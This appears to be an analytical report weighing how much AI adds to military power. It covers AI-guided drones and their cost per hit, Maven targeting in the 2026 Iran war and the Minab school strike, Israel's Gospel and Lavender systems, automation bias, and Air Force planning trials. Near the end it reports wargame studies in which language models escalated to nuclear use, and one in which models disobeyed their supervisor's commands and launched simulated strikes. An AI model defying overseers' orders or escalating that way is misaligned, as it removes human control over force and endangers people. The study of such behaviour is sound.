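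According to Axe, AI spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to middle-strike drones in 2026. A source told the defence publisher Janes that most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet, an American middle-strike drone, used AI guidance. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI, founded its maker, Perennial Autonomy. These reports show that the share of drones with AI has grown a great deal since 2024, but they give no figure for all drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reported in August that many FPV drones now had some AI, but that most were still only as good as their pilots.

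Enthusiasts can overstate even a large gain. Breaking Defense calculated that a million AI drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If a million is half the fleet, total hits would rise only 2 to 2.5 times, because the other half would not improve. Even an all-AI fleet would score only three or four times as many hits. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that greatly superior AI can make its owner "10,000 times more effective", which is far beyond any gain in the drone figures.

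### What a hit costs

The cost per hit, which is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit, is a better measure than the hit rate alone. In the table below, an ordinary drone costs $500 and terminal guidance adds $100, the top of the $50 to $100 range that CSIS gives for The Fourth Law's module. The hit rates of 15%, 40% and 75% are the midpoints of CSIS's ranges. The effects of jamming and decoys are invented to show how the result changes. Fibre-optic drones, discussed below, are assumed to hit as often as AI ones.

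| Situation | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary drone, typical pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Ordinary drone, highly skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| Ordinary drone, jammer beside the target | $500 | 5% | $10,000 |
| Terminal guidance, jammer beside the target | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| Terminal guidance, half lost before lock-on | $600 | 37.5% | $1,600 |
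| The same, and a third of the rest hit decoys | $600 | 25% | $2,400 |
| Fibre-optic drone, cable at $300 | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |
| Fibre-optic drone, cable at $2,500 | $3,000 | 75% | $4,000 |

Terminal guidance is cheap enough to be worth buying even if its sellers greatly exaggerate how well it works. At these prices, it pays for itself if it raises a typical pilot's hit rate from 15% to just over 18%. The extra $100 may even overstate the added cost. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a drone in the $500 class that already includes terminal guidance and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away.

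The advantage of a drone that can lock onto a target depends heavily on where the enemy places its jammers. A jammer beside the target stops an ordinary drone but has no effect on one that has already locked on, while a jammer near the front line can stop either drone before its pilot has seen a target. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that the Russians were placing jammers along the front, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch.

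Decoys can make the software misidentify targets. CSIS says that AI can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes them. The AI drone's advantage over a piloted one shrinks if decoys fool only the software. If they fool the pilot equally often, the AI drone keeps its relative advantage, but both kinds of drone become more expensive.

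Not every hit destroys the target. CSIS notes that the software can usually get a drone to a tank but cannot reliably strike the tank's weakest point. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that half of the software's hits destroy the tank, compared with 80% of a highly skilled pilot's. The cost per tank destroyed would then be $1,600 with the software and about $1,560 without it. An army with excellent pilots and many tanks to destroy might therefore gain little from the first generation of terminal guidance.

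The main alternative to AI guidance is a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had turned out far more effective than AI targeting. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

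But the Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool of cable that once cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, and that both sides import most of their cable from China. At the new price, fibre goes from being a close competitor of terminal guidance in the table to being the more expensive choice, at least for long flights, which need more cable. Part of the military value of AI guidance therefore depends on the price of cable. The newspaper also says that Ukraine relies on fibre far less than Russia does, which may still be true of Ukraine's forces as a whole despite the National Guard's figure.

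### Small models on cheap chips

None of this requires a frontier model on the drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images and run them on inexpensive chips, often starting from vision software that anyone can download. Azhnyuk told NPR that this AI is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centers and powers Claude.

Military drones do use civilian technology, but much of it comes from consumer goods. Azhnyuk's earlier company sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. The American firm Skydio built software to follow athletes in 2014. It later adapted the software for military use and has sent about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine. Neither case suggests that the country with the best frontier model will have the best drones.

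That could change as drones do more on their own. A drone that chooses its own targets must tell a working tank from a wreck and a soldier from a civilian. Steckler writes that the kind of vision model usually fitted to drones has roughly stopped improving on the leading tests. Newer systems that combine images with reasoning in language are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations, and they are too slow for the small computers that a cheap drone can carry. Even at detecting objects, the best models that run on such computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

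Frontier models may still help indirectly, by writing code or sorting training images, and engineers may learn to fit more of the models' abilities onto small chips. A country with better frontier models would then get better drones sooner. For now, though, a drone maker has more use for recent pictures of Russian vehicles than for a larger model. CSIS notes that encryption can slow an enemy who tries to copy the software, while copying the hardware takes only weeks. Encryption might therefore preserve a lead for a while, but the lead would be in combat data and engineering rather than in frontier models.

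### Fighters, Replicator and the new American command

The United States has tested AI on far more expensive aircraft. In a 2020 DARPA contest, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The AI had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real pilot does not have. In 2023, DARPA and the Air Force let AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over, but officials would not say which side won. In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the software company Helsing, both of which sell military equipment, had an AI fly a Gripen fighter in mock long-range combat.

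These tests show that AI can fly a fast jet aggressively without crashing. They provide little evidence of how much AI would add in a war, where the enemy jams radars, uses decoys and does not follow agreed rules. The dogfighting programs also learned largely by trial and error in simulators, so their success is not evidence that chatbots have military value.

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, promising several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Press reports put deliveries by the deadline in the hundreds. Although the programme was for autonomous systems, one of its first purchases, the Switchblade 600, is a flying bomb that leaves the main decision, the choice of target, to its operator.

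On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin work by 1 October. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come.

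Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less to destroy things than the enemy spends to build or protect them. This is a sensible aim, and it depends partly on the cost per hit.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets rules for autonomous weapons. It allows them but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

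Under the directive, The Fourth Law's drone would count as semi-autonomous and the Russian swarm, if the reports are right, as autonomous. The Hornet is harder to classify. It can reportedly identify targets by itself, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that AI's precise role is very difficult to know. The same drone could count as either, depending on how its operators set the software, and nobody can tell which from a video of the strike.

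A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without Congress. Because it is departmental policy, it seems to be among the requirements that the January 2026 strategy allows a board to waive. Treaty talks might one day lead to a firmer limit.

### Have drones transformed war?

Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones now account for 95% of strikes on the battlefield and wants an "Army of Robots". Fedorov championed the drone programme, so he is not neutral, but the claim that drones do most of the damage is plausible. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry.

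Some scholars nevertheless argue that drones fit a familiar pattern, in which a new weapon does great harm until the other side adapts. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are part of an old contest between hiding and finding in air warfare, and that air defences and jamming can still beat them. Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that tank losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the world wars, and that armies could still limit the damage by spreading out, taking cover and coordinating their weapons.

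Both works, however, appeared before the largest growth in drone use. Plichta also disputes the assumption that drones are easy to shoot down. Plichta's study of Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian military and industrial sites up to January 2025 found that they did severe harm despite air defences. Such attacks can succeed even if most of the drones don't get through. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which summarises research by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that about 10% reach their targets when Russian defences are saturated or broken through. At that rate, if each drone cost $100,000, a hit would cost about $1 million, which is cheap if it shuts down a refinery.

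Adapting may also be harder now. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that moving supply depots away from the front leaves long, lightly guarded roads where drones can hunt for convoys. Some Ukrainian drones have also dropped mines on highways. Axe thinks AI-assisted middle-strike drones may prove decisive.

Even so, an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them well with infantry, artillery and other tools. This is close to what Biddle would have predicted. It seems that drones have changed how armies fight, but that armies still need other forces and weapons to turn drone strikes into battlefield results.

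The debate is more about drones than about AI. Drones already dominated much of the front by 2024, when about one in 200 of those Ukraine built had AI guidance. The 2026 campaign against Russian supply lines is better evidence for AI, because its drones hit moving trucks far behind the front, where radio links are fragile. But Ukraine was also launching many more of them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that mid-range strikes had quadrupled between February and April. Comparing how often a Hornet hits with its guidance on and off would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of numbers.

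## Measuring what AI adds to targeting

Terminal guidance helps with the last few hundred metres of a strike, but well before that somebody has to decide what is worth hitting and which weapon to use. The US armed forces now do much of this work in Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Its supporters credit it with a tenfold rise in the number of targets American forces can strike in a day. This claim is harder to assess than a drone's hit rate, because a targeting system can increase the number of strikes without making it clearer whether they were the right ones.

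### The targeting cycle inside Maven

Maven begins by merging data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Many of these come in incompatible formats, and analysts used to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are literally true, a system that did all the gathering would let the same staff analyse about 33 times as much, even if they got no better at recognising a missile launcher.

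The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

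Maven can then rank the targets. Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to classified networks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander can now ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of importance. Language models can also answer an analyst's questions in plain English and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections.

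Another algorithm proposes aircraft or units that could strike the target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A person decides whether to approve the strike and can order it in the same program. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. After the strike, analysts use drone or satellite feeds to assess the damage. According to Klare, the system can review their damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

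Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this process used to require eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Much of the gain from putting everything on one screen comes from ordinary software engineering. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the degree of automation varies by task and that the amount of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear.

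### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven started with a much smaller job. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and in 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset, set up a team under Cukor to search it with software. Google supplied algorithms but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Lawfare reports that Google's algorithms still supported the work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work.

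Early users saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a dedicated program, and Palantir's prototype eventually became Maven Smart System. The army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, helped shape it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. These began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days based on the soldiers' feedback.

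The best-known claim about Maven comes from those exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of an American cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. She and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one of the development exercises. She wrote that details of how the army applies the system were not appropriate to publish, which makes the comparison hard to check.

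Even if the comparison is accurate, AI cannot account for the whole hundredfold difference. The army of 2023 also had better satellites, faster networks and twenty years of improvements in ordinary databases. Its targets were on a practice range, where nobody was hiding among civilians or trying to deceive the software. People tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the figure. By March 2026 Tech Brew was reporting that AI had apparently reduced the work to about 20 people in Iran, although that number is the size of a cell in an exercise, not a count of people who worked on the war.

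Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. If 20 people divided the decisions among themselves, with one person making each, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven has since spread well beyond one corps. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

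### The Iran campaign in numbers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The 38-day total averages about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace.

CSIS describes the opening day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Steckler reports similar figures from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped to build Maven and produces its computer-vision models. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

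These figures may be accurate for a targeting staff but not for the military as a whole. According to War on the Rocks, the opening of the Iran campaign was more than double the size of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces could manage nearly half as much in 2003, Maven did not multiply their total striking power by ten. One likely reason is that armed forces prepare many targets long before a war. The building that American forces hit in the Iranian city of Minab had been on a US target list for years. Some of the first day's targets would therefore have been available without AI, which probably helped more with targets that analysts found, or that moved, after the fighting began.

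At 5,000 targets a day, a staff could have processed all 13,000 targets in less than three days. The campaign took 38 days, so something else must have limited it, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. An even faster targeting system would have done little to relieve such limits.

Other figures measure how much people used the system. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that unclassified use rose by 38% from one month to the next during the campaign and classified use by 89%. Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level. At one point it reached about 20 billion tokens a day, which would be 250,000 for each of 80,000 users, or about as much as a heavy user of a commercial model who writes code. Staff under pressure evidently found the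 tools worth using. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what staff produced with the tools in the Iran conflict.

### Targets struck and wars won

The White House said the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. These counts measure effort rather than success, because a strike may miss, hit a decoy or destroy something the enemy can replace in a week.

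Suppose an enemy has 100 mobile missile launchers. On Monday an air force strikes 300 targets, destroying 10 launchers and 290 mostly empty warehouses. On Tuesday it strikes 50 targets and destroys 40 launchers. Counting targets struck would make Monday look six times better, even though Tuesday's strikes destroyed four times as many launchers.

Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, found that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran, but that this had "neither led to strategic success" nor changed how America fights. He compared the number of targets with the number of attack sorties in Vietnam, which reached the hundreds of thousands and was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

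Supporters of Maven can reply that this test is unfair, because a targeting system may do its job well in a war whose aims bombing could not achieve, and the people who chose those aims are then to blame. They can also point to a more direct benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources as saying that Maven and Claude were reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Military officials likewise described hitting Iranian forces so quickly and continuously that those forces could not rebuild. Speed matters, for example, against a missile launcher that moves every few hours.

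This reply is reasonable, and analysts could test it by counting how many missiles Iran fired each day, how many launchers survived and how soon damaged air defences worked again. They would then need to separate Maven's contribution from that of the aircraft, munitions and intelligence that any such campaign requires. Until someone does this, the Iran war supports the claim that AI helps staff process targets faster, but gives much weaker support to the claim that AI brings a large military advantage, which the dual-use argument needs.

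### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, between about 10:00 and 10:45, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

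The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the base. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images also showed new entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that label to produce strike coordinates without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

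People had several chances to catch the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not communicate with one another. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes the analyst's concerns as ignored and says the military kept revalidating the school as a target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that staff later ignored alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, which told them to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". If so, staff trusted the software too little at this step.

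Sources disagree about AI's role in the Iran school strike. In March 2026 officials told The New York Times that the error was probably not the result of new technology. The New York Times (2026) added that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. RUSI's analysts also blame people, but think that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved somewhere in tracking the target, modelling the strike or choosing the weapon. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but writes that a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised.

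The first accusation is that AI picked out the school as a target. The public evidence points against this, since the building was on a target list before the military had Claude, and the false label came from a conventional database. The second is that people who had grown used to fast, software-driven targeting checked too little. Nobody outside the inquiry can settle this yet. The March statements that blamed "human error" do not rule it out, because failing to check a machine's output is also a human error.

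Even the Pentagon may find it hard to determine what AI adds to its targeting. After an American strike in February 2024 killed a man in Iraq or Syria, a military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. An armed force that doesn't record which strikes used AI cannot learn how often AI contributes to mistakes or prevents them.

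Investigators submitted their findings on Minab to CENTCOM in April. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). A nearby base would not by itself make a school a lawful target, and Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

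CENTCOM has turned to AI for part of the remedy. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. This is a good use of the technology, because a program that compared the label with recent images and the school's website might well have caught the error that people missed. But Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so its warning would help only if someone acted on it.

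### Gospel and Lavender

Israel was using AI to produce targets in large numbers before the Iran war. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to strike. A former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces said that such a system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before the military had it. That is a 730-fold increase if the system runs every day. This doesn't measure how many of the new targets mattered. An army that raises its output this much has probably either found many targets it used to miss or lowered its standard for what counts as a target.

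Lavender identifies people as possible targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. The military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong, but officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

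If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, the system misidentified about 3,700 people. A 20-second review is too short to find them. Reviewing every name at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law.

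Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. But they had used the system, several of them gave similar accounts, and they had no obvious reason to make their own conduct look worse. The military's reply also does not rebut all of the accusation. A database that combines several sources into a list of suspects can have the same effect as a system that predicts who is a militant, so the dispute over what to call Lavender matters less than the time and information its users had. A rule that requires independent review does not show how long officers spent on it under pressure.

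### How much checking a person can do

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on 1,000 targets. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. This staffing is an assumption borrowed from the exercises, because the actual number of reviewers for Iran is not public. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, the same reviewers would have about 42 minutes per target. At 5,000 a day, they would have less than three minutes, or less than a minute and a half if two people had to approve each target.

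More review time helps only if reviewers have something independent to check the target against. A reviewer with fourteen minutes might have time to compare the Minab building with a recent satellite image, but would have to suspect a mistake or work under a rule that requires the comparison. Semafor points out that people who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

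They must also be willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, as when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel gauge that has set off no alarm. They may also follow a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence in front of them.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without it did. They also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The students without the aid did better on those events.

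Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Reading a mammogram is fairly similar to looking for a launcher in a satellite image, and the radiologists were working without an enemy or a deadline.

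*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is the closest of these experiments to a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task, then offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the result cannot be applied directly to trained targeting officers. But it suggests that a short introductory course, which an army might give when introducing AI quickly to millions of staff, could leave them with the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to over-rely on AI.

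The number of mistakes that get past review depends on this same bias as well as on the software's error rate. Suppose that Maven labels 1,000 objects and gets 400 wrong, as the 60% accuracy figure would imply. Reviewers who catch 84% of the mistakes leave 64 in place. Reviewers who catch only half, because they have come to trust the yellow boxes, leave 200. Improving the software to 80% accuracy would cut its mistakes to 200, but if reviewers then relaxed and caught only 60% of those, 80 would get through, more than the 64 that careful reviewers missed with the worse software.

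Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. That is the best argument for systems like Maven, and the fix after Minab illustrates it. But it depends on people continuing to check. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approving a target could become "a mere formality". Commanders could test for this during exercises by adding known false targets, such as a clinic with an old military label, to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve.

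## Measuring what frontier models add to planning and cyber operations

The guidance software on a Ukrainian drone uses small models, and much of Maven's speed comes from putting several systems on one screen. An army could have both without its country leading in AI. The strong version of the dual-use argument depends on frontier models in particular mattering in war and doing things that last year's models would not. They seem most likely to meet that standard in headquarters, where they read and write for the staff, and in cyber operations, where they look for weaknesses in an opponent's computers.

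### What a language model does for a staff

Much of a military staff's work is reading reports and writing plans. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that the model's main task was to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and find relevant information faster than an analyst could. The source did not say how much worse an older model would have been at this.

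A model can also draft courses of action, which outline who does what, in what order and with what support. For example, it might set out several routes a bomber could take to a target, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling and jamming. Finally, a model can work as an agent, using other software to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, running a simulation and revising a plan.

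The Pentagon is paying companies to develop AI for military planning and intelligence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a system from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that American commands in the Pacific and Europe are piloting for wargames and large-scale planning. It also lists a June 2025 contract with OpenAI to develop agents for intelligence and decision-making. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that AI was an important enabler in the Iran war but that traditional contractors supplied 98% of the weapons. He said the United States could have fought without AI, though this would have been "less desirable".

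### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public comparisons of software with human planners come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In the second and third experiments, six companies and a team of military developers built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of human crews.

| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
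|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Draft courses of action for varied problems |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Usable plans, people | No figure published | 48% |
| Usable plans, software | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |
| Who ran and graded it | The Air Force | The Air Force |

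The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in DASH-2 the software produced ten options while the operators produced three. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a much larger ratio of 30 to 1, and reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

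That is about 300 solutions per problem, and someone has to pick out the valid ones. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a suggested correction. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and some of the errors would be hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

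DASH-3 is more impressive because the software also beat people on quality. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, compares 97% usable plans with 48%, but the 97% is for the best tool and the 48% is for people in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew.

The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained many of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but some of the problems concerned other fields, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. They had an hour, about 20 pages of new documents, and unclassified approximations of their usual data. One participant had two years' training and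 no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked the documents and spreadsheets so that its software could process them, which means that score partly reflects human work.

The result still has some value, because wars produce many unfamiliar problems and software that retains every line of a briefing could help a tired planner. But the time saved may be smaller than it looks. Ohlund said that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7%. Developers could automate other steps too, but none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use at the time.

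Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false statements that language models make with confidence), but the tools were working from a fixed set of data, which helps prevent them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the frontier models of the time hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but a staff that moves from a prepared briefing to open questions should still expect reliability to change.

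DASH did not test what the strong version of the dual-use argument claims. The Air Force did not name the companies or publish a comparison between frontier models and weaker ones, and ordinary planning software can also weigh fuel, routes and timing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment that improved the design by measuring baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, but it gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

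### Models in simulated crises

A commander who asks a model how to respond to an enemy's mobilisation relies on its judgment as well as its speed. Researchers have studied that judgment by having models make decisions for fictional countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 days, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly and even when the game began peacefully. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results, and that the results were not strong evidence of how such agents would behave in general.

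A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that escalation depended heavily on the set-up. They repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country could have scored very well by conceding everything it wanted.

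Few studies compare models with people. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts, then had models simulate the same teams. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked what the team would do.

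*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some of the models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and enhanced reasoning did not prevent this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons, according to a summary from King's College London. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by choice and twice because the game randomly escalated a model's move to simulate an accident. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions,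 which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

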